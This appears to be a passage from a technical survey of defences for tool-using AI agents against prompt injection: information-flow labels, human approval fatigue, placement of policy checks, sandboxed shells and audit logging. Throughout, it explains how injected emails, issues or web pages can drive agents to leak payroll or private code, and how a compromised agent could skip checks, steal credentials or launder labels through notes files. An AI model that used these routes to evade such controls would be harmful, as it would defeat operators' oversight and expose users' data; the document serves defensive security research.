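FIDES's planner has no access to the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and lose access to a tool it needs later. To avoid this, Kolluri and colleagues modified FIDES to create Prudentia, an agent whose main model is given its context label and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it will make next. The policy engine is unchanged, so a bad plan can cause more denials but can't get a forbidden call through.

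Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse text. Suppose an email contains ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential call. If the model reads the email as untrusted, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can make the calls without asking again. But the user then has to notice anything malicious in the email before seeing what the agent will do with it. If the user misses an attack, the attacker can trigger any later call that requires only a trusted context. Prudentia has no equivalent for confidential data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the call.

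Kolluri and colleagues also question how earlier studies measured the legitimate work lost to the rules. Those studies compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected one that never needed it. Many products do ask a person before consequential calls, so Kolluri and colleagues measure how much of that approval work labels can replace.

Let *v*(*i*) be the number of calls in task *i* that need a person's approval. For *n* tasks, the researchers define

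TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with as many as it needs. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the sum of *v*(*i*) over all completed tasks.

The evaluation used AgentDojo with FIDES's policies, with five runs of each test and no attacks. Each cell below gives TCR@0, TCR@∞ and the total number of approvals.

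| Model | Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | Ordinary agent with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 72.2% / 59.4 | 38.4% / 72.2% / 39.4 | 50.3% / 56.3% / 7.8 | 42.5% / 61.4% / 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% / 62.5% / 48.2 | 35.5% / 62.5% / 32.4 | 50.1% / 64.3% / 18.8 | 59.1% / 69.8% / 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% / 70.1% / 48.6 | 42.5% / 70.1% / 34.6 | 53.2% / 75.7% / 36.8 | 59.4% / 73.2% / 19.2 |
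| GPT-5 | 35.1% / 72.3% / 52.0 | 43.4% / 72.3% / 40.4 | 57.1% / 78.9% / 41.3 | 72.7% / 80.0% / 7.3 |

Prudentia's result with GPT-5 is the best evidence that labels needn't block much legitimate work. Prudentia completed 72.7 per cent of the tasks without approvals, about as many as the ordinary agent completed with 52 approvals. With GPT-4o, however, it completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and needed three times as many approvals in total. The method seems to require a model that can plan around restrictions.

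The approval totals can be misleading because they cover only completed tasks. FIDES needed 7.8 approvals with GPT-4o partly because it completed fewer tasks. Planning also adds to the cost: on GPT-4o, a workspace task cost an estimated 3.9 US cents with Prudentia, compared with 1.7 with FIDES and 1.0 with the ordinary agent with labels.

On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded. But WASP's user tasks are close to the easiest case for this kind of defence, because they consist of posting a comment or voting for a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text.

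### Asking a person

Most of these systems can refer a blocked call to a person instead of refusing it. This recovers legitimate work only if people approve the right calls. Let *a* be the share of attacks that produce an approval request for the attacker's call, and *q* the probability that the user approves such a request. If the policy blocks every other route, then

attack success rate = *a* × *q*.

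If 30 per cent of attacks lead to an approval request and the user approves half of those requests without reading them, 15 per cent of attacks succeed, however good the labels are.

The published tests mostly assume *q* is zero. Kim and colleagues count an attack as stopped if PFI alerts the user. Kolluri and colleagues assume the user approves every legitimate call and stops every malicious one, and their tests involve no real users. Shi and colleagues assume the opposite for Progent and approve every new permission automatically.

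People probably don't read every request. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2016 article on security fatigue and a 2011 study of what affects whether users of clinical software accept its alerts. Both support this concern, but neither measures how often someone would approve a malicious tool call.

Asking users less often might make them more attentive, but it doesn't by itself make a system safe. In Kim and colleagues' tests, IsolateGPT asked the user only 0.04 times per task, and attacks succeeded in 72.16 per cent of tasks because it rarely asked when it should have.

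The content of the request also matters. Agent Framework shows the name of the tool and the label that caused the block. For request 4 in the office, the owner would learn that the context is private but would still have to check whether the email contains anything from the payroll. PFI shows the untrusted text, its source and where it would go. This is more useful but takes longer to read. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may try to manipulate what the user sees and leave the design of a safer interface to future work.

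Labels can't replace every human approval, because a model can make mistakes even in a trusted context. A firm that wants a person to catch those mistakes still has to require approval for some calls that the policy permits.

### Comparing the results

The studies use similar names for quite different tests.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Why its figures differ from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo | GPT-4o, o1 | refuses calls that violate the policy |
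| Prudentia | AgentDojo | GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 | assumes a person approves legitimate calls |
| PFI | modified AgentDojo | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | adds attacks and alerts the user |
| CaMeL in several agents | AssetOpsBench, multi-agent AgentDojo | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, two Gemini 2.5 models | uses no data policies |

Only the results from Costa and colleagues and from Kolluri and colleagues match closely enough to compare, and only for GPT-4o without attacks. In the first paper, FIDES completed an average of 52 per cent of tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each suite. In the second, it completed 50.3 per cent without approvals. The ordinary agent without checks completed 82 per cent in the first paper and 72.2 per cent in the second, so using FIDES reduced completion by 30 points in one and 22 in the other. The results differed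 this much even though the two teams overlapped and used the same benchmark, the same policies and nominally the same model. An estimate from a single paper could easily be off by several points.

MetaPermit's completion rates also varied widely between suites. They come from different models and from tasks under attack, so they don't show whether permissions derived from the task block less work than labels do.

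To settle that, researchers would first need a representative sample of real requests, classified by whether the next call depends on untrusted text. In AgentDojo, the share of tasks with this dependence ranges from 5 per cent in the workspace suite to 44 per cent in banking, so the mix of tasks could determine which defence looks best.

The researchers would then give the same tasks and models to Prudentia, MetaPermit, an agent with fixed labels, and an agent that asks before every consequential call. Real users would handle the approvals during a normal working day, with occasional malicious requests among the legitimate ones. The attackers could adapt to each defence. The researchers would record completed tasks, successful attacks, the time users spent on approvals, and how often users approved a malicious call or refused a legitimate one.

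Researchers should also vary the number of approval requests while keeping the malicious ones the same, to test whether people catch more attacks when requests are rare. If they do, an agent that makes fewer requests by planning its work around its restrictions improves security as well as saving time; otherwise, it only saves time.

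## Where the check is placed, and what it can see

Rules A, B and C rely on every tool call passing through the policy engine before it reaches a tool. Whether that happens depends on where the firm runs the engine. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but a compromised agent can avoid it more easily.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the classical requirement for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The main worry was a legitimate user who writes a program to take control of the system. The proposed answer was a reference monitor, which compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. It must meet three conditions:

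- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every access;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the second condition one of their eight design principles and called it complete mediation. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must also meet the other two conditions.

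A Honeywell operating system of the time failed the test because it had at least 200,000 instructions and mostly ran with its memory checks switched off. A language model that approves tool calls is much harder to analyse than that system, but the office's three rules fit on a page.

### Four places for the check

A prompt injection changes the model's output, but the agent's program still runs as written. An attacker who compromises the agent's process runs their own code in it. The last column of the table covers compromised processes.

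| Where the check runs | Information it has | What it can't observe | If the agent's process is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | the conversation, labels, arguments and final answer | what a tool does once it runs | the attacker can skip or change the check |
| A separate client program | labels, arguments, results and the answer it displays | connections the agent opens itself | the check holds only for calls through the client |
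| A gateway between clients and tools | tool labels, arguments, results and the history of calls | built-in tools, the final answer and, usually, the user's request | the check holds only for calls through the gateway |
| The operating system or network | files opened, programs started and destinations | context labels and the content of encrypted messages | the check holds unless the attacker also breaks the isolation |

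A check inside the agent's process can work against an ordinary injection, because text in a web page can't rewrite the program. It offers little protection against an attacker who can run code in that process. AgentGuard makes its decisions on a central server, but the client library in the agent's process enforces them, so a compromised agent can ignore a denial. In many desktop products the client and the agent also share a process, which puts both in the first row.

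Silverlock recommends checking both tool calls and network traffic. The program that handles tool calls can distinguish a read from an update and restrict the arguments. Network traffic usually reveals only the destination and some technical details, but network rules also cover programs that the agent starts. Without those rules, an agent could avoid every tool check by opening its own connection to the internet. Because the two checks are separate, a bug in one doesn't disable the other, although both fail if they share a faulty policy.

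The check must also examine the same call that later runs. Silverlock's design fixes the complete request, including its recipient, before authorising it. When Liu (2026) removed a similar safeguard in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, the check relied on the caller's description of the resource instead of finding out which resource the tool would open, and an unauthorised read succeeded.

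### What a gateway gains and misses

To use a gateway, the firm lists it in each agent's configuration in place of the four tools. One policy then covers both agents without changes to their code. But if the coordinator's web search is built into its own application, the gateway never receives the web page, so the context label stays trusted and Rule C allows the injected call to change_access.

Liu compared a gateway with HCP, a central runtime that manages the agent's tasks itself. Both enforced the same eight requirements on permissions, delegation, data transfers and approvals. Each blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. With weaker checks and an operator who approved every prompt, 11 attacks succeeded. Liu built the gateway to match HCP, so the matching results are unsurprising, but they show that a gateway can enforce these requirements. The comparison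 excludes malicious code in the same process, where the check's location would matter most.

A second experiment compared three ways to control data, using real MCP servers. Per-call permissions check the caller, tool and target. A session budget blocks writes and sends once the session has read a secret. Handles, like the variables in FIDES, give the agent a reference instead of the secret. The controller then checks the label when the agent asks to move the content.

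| Situation | Per-call permissions | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A write to a file the agent may not change | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| A secret copied to a permitted private file | completed | refused | completed |
| An unrelated note sent after reading a secret | completed | refused | completed |
| A secret sent to an outside address | leaked | blocked | blocked |
| A secret the agent already has as plain text, sent outside | leaked | blocked | leaked |
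| A secret with a missing or wrong label | leaked | leaked | leaked |

Per-call permissions fail in the fourth row because the call sends the secret to a permitted destination in an ordinary argument. Handles are the best of the three for useful work, but only if the secret never enters the agent's context as text.

### SAMOS: a gateway with two labels per tool

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a gateway called SAMOS. Each tool has a read label and a write label for confidentiality, each set to high or low. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and an administrator can change them. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files, environment variables and programs the tool may use. Ntousakis argues that labelling tools is more practical than labelling every piece of data.

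SAMOS keeps one confidentiality level for each session. Ntousakis demonstrates it on an attack like the one on contoso/core, in which a public GitHub issue asks the agent to publish private information. The gateway sets the session to low when the agent lists the public issues. It then blocks the injected agent from reading a private repository, which has a high label.

FIDES would allow the read and stop the publication. SAMOS is stricter, so an agent that reads a public bug report can't then open the private code it needs to fix the bug.

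The result is less clear when the agent reads the private repository first. Ntousakis writes that each tool call updates the session's level, but doesn't specify whether a high level can drop. If it can, the agent could lower the level by reading a public issue and then publish the private text. The gateway has to keep the higher level to prevent this.

GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private repositories, so one read label can't describe it. Ntousakis suggests that the tool return a label with each result, or that the developer split it into a public tool and a private one. If the tool returns labels, the gateway must hold back each result until it has checked the label. If the tool is split, the gateway can refuse a call before it runs, but the public tool must itself reject private repositories.

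The case study is the only evaluation. Ntousakis reports no attack success rate, completion rate or delay, so the claim that SAMOS preserves the server's original functionality rests on one example.

### The shell as a labelling problem

Suppose the firm gives the coordinator a fifth tool, run_shell, which runs any command on the office computer. One command can sort a list, another delete it, and a third send it to a stranger. No single boundary or impact level describes all three, and the sensitivity of the result depends on which file the command reads.

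The engine could inspect the command itself. It would recognise an obvious upload, but a command can also run a script that the agent has just written, and no checker can work out what every possible program will do.

A shell can also let an agent bypass its other tools. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes how an injected agent with a shell could search configuration files, SSH keys and logs for credentials, then upload them or hide them in a public issue. If the coordinator finds the payroll service's key this way, it can read payroll data without calling read_payroll, so Rule A never runs. If the shell has permission to edit the agent's program or policy files, a prompt injection can also lead to a compromised process.

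Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" to mean giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it can't release the data. For a shell, the operating system and network have to provide confinement. The firm could run the shell in a container (an isolated environment) that has copies of ordinary files but no credentials and no outside connection.

The table compares an unrestricted shell, labelled in two different ways, with a shell in this container, which is labelled internal and low-impact. The owner asks for all the work except the deletion.

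| Situation | Unrestricted, labelled internal and low-impact | Unrestricted, labelled external sink and high-impact | In the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator reads the payroll, then sorts a guest list | allowed | denied | allowed |
| The coordinator reads the payroll, then uploads it | allowed | denied | the connection fails |
| One script uses a stored key to fetch the payroll, then uploads it | allowed | allowed | the script finds no key and can't connect |
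| An injected web page makes the coordinator delete the firm's files | allowed | denied | the shell deletes only copies |
| The coordinator downloads a software package | allowed | allowed | the connection fails |

The strict labels miss the third case because the payroll isn't in the context when the engine checks the call. In the container, the isolation makes the permissive labels accurate.

The drawback is that the download fails. The firm could allow connections to one package site, but a script could then leak data there if the site accepts uploads. Two shells would be safer, one with payroll files and no network connection, the other with a network connection and no payroll files. The firm can label the first as returning highly sensitive data and the second as an external sink, and Rule B then works as intended.

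### AgentBound: declarations that the system enforces

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of isolation to MCP servers. Each server has a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The user approves specific folders and addresses, and a container blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't have to change. A dishonest provider gains much less from a false declaration here than from a false MCP hint, because a server that declares no network access gets none.

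A language model can write the manifests from source code. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of these generated manifests to the servers' developers, and 71 got no response. Developers accepted 17, rejected four and were still discussing the other four. The reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is therefore 17 out of the 21 manifests that developers had either accepted or rejected.

In a separate test on 48 servers, 28 generated manifests matched human-written ones exactly. Most errors were missing capabilities, which would stop part of a server from working but wouldn't give it extra access.

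The shell remains a problem because AgentBound treats running commands as a single capability. Some of the servers control a connected phone through the command line. When the researchers had the model use Android's permissions instead, it listed access to text messages and the camera for these servers, which they counted as errors because AgentBound's shell capability covers that access. A user who approves the shell capability learns very little about what the server can do, unless the container also restricts its files and connections.

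AgentBound stopped nine attacks that tried to use files, commands or addresses outside the permitted set. It didn't stop an attack on a database that the server was allowed to use, or a tool description with instructions to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because both stayed within the granted permissions. Similarly, the coordinator can still email the payroll to a stranger through the office's mail server, even if that server may connect only to the firm's email provider.

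Containers added only a few hundred milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation on average. However, a malicious installation script may be able to use the open network connection, because AgentBound downloads and installs the server's package before it applies the network rules.

The protection also depends on Docker and the Linux kernel. Anderson's third condition requires complete testing, and both are much too large for that.

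### Three layers in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines isolation, a gateway and delayed writes with the integrity filter. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the design accounts for an attacker who completely takes over the agent's container.

| Layer | What it controls | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | which memory, files and connections each component can reach | attacks through flaws in the kernel, container software, firewall or gateway |
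| Configuration | which components run, how they connect and which credentials they get | misuse of a permitted connection |
| Planning | the stages of the job, their permissions and what passes between them | failures of isolation, or credentials given to the wrong component |

An attack on a workflow would meet these controls in turn:

1. The injected agent looks for credentials. It has read-only permissions, the gateway holds the tool credentials, and a separate proxy holds the key for the language model.
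2. The agent tries to contact the attacker's website. The firewall blocks any domain that isn't on the workflow's list.
3. The agent proposes a pull request. The system stores the proposal instead of publishing it.
4. After the agent exits, fixed checks limit the type and number of changes, and remove secrets and unapproved links. A second AI agent looks for leaks and malicious code.
5. If the proposal passes, a separate job with permission to write publishes it.

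The proxy keeps an attacker from stealing the model key, but code inside the agent's container can still send requests through the proxy.

Private source code is harder to protect than credentials. If an agent can read a private repository, it can copy code into a proposed public comment. A filter that removes tokens and links would leave ordinary code in place, so protection depends largely on the second agent, which an attacker may be able to fool.

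Delayed writes suit a job that runs overnight and leaves its proposals for the morning, but not a coordinator that has to create an account before it can email the login details.

### What a log has to record

An operator who investigates a leak needs to know why the engine allowed the call. The names of the agent and tool aren't enough, because their labels may have changed since, and the context label changes within a run. To repeat the decision, the auditor needs both labels as they were at the time, the rule that matched and the version of the policy. For a denied email to the caterer, the office's record might be:

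```
call:            run 118, call 7
subject:         coordinator, high trust, acting for the owner
context label:   trusted; readers: owner, bookkeeper, accountant
object:          send_email, external sink, low impact
recipient:       caterer
rule matched:    Rule B, with readers
policy version:  14
decision:        deny
outcome:         not sent
```

The auditor can apply version 14 of the policy to these values and should get the same denial. If the firm adds the caterer to the payroll's readers the next day, the old record still makes sense.

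Records of allowed calls need as much detail as records of denied ones, because any leak that gets through will be among the allowed calls. This is especially true in a system that allows whatever no rule forbids. When such a system allows a call because no rule matched, the record should state that. In Liu's tests, HCP kept sufficient records for all 18 attacks but only 21 of the 25 legitimate workflows, while the gateway kept sufficient records for every attack and workflow.

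The component that enforces the decision should write the record, because a compromised agent can omit or falsify its own records. Silverlock also recommends recording the enforcing component, the requested and actual scope, and the outcome, as well as stating what the log doesn't cover, such as encrypted traffic. Copying every argument into the log would create another store of payroll data, so the firm has to limit what it keeps and who can read it.

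Logs also take up space. HCP created 10,003 entries over 1,000 workflows and kept them in memory, where they would be lost if the program stopped.

### Text on the screen and flows between sessions

The office's rules apply only to tool calls, so they don't cover an agent's final answer. If the owner asks the coordinator about a salary in a chat channel that the trainee can also read, the answer discloses the salary to the trainee.

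The firm could treat the answer as an external sink whose recipients are everyone in the channel. The client program would have to enforce this, because a gateway for tool calls never receives the answer and the network carries it only in encrypted form. Even then, someone with permission to see the salary could type it into another program.

Separate sessions create another gap. In SAMOS, each new connection to a server starts a session, at low confidentiality by default. The coordinator could save salaries in a notes file on Monday, then read the file in a new session on Tuesday and email its contents to a client. If the notes tool has a low read label, nothing in Tuesday's session shows that the text came from the payroll.

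MCP itself no longer has sessions, so a gateway needs some other way to link calls, such as an identifier from the client. A compromised client could clear the history by sending a new identifier with every call.

The notes file needs a stored label that changes when an agent writes to the file, as in FIDES's formal model. Without stored labels, the firm would have to treat every file the coordinator can write to as payroll data, so the coordinator could no longer email the caterer after opening its own notes. Even with stored labels, an agent with an unrestricted shell could copy the text to an unlabelled file.
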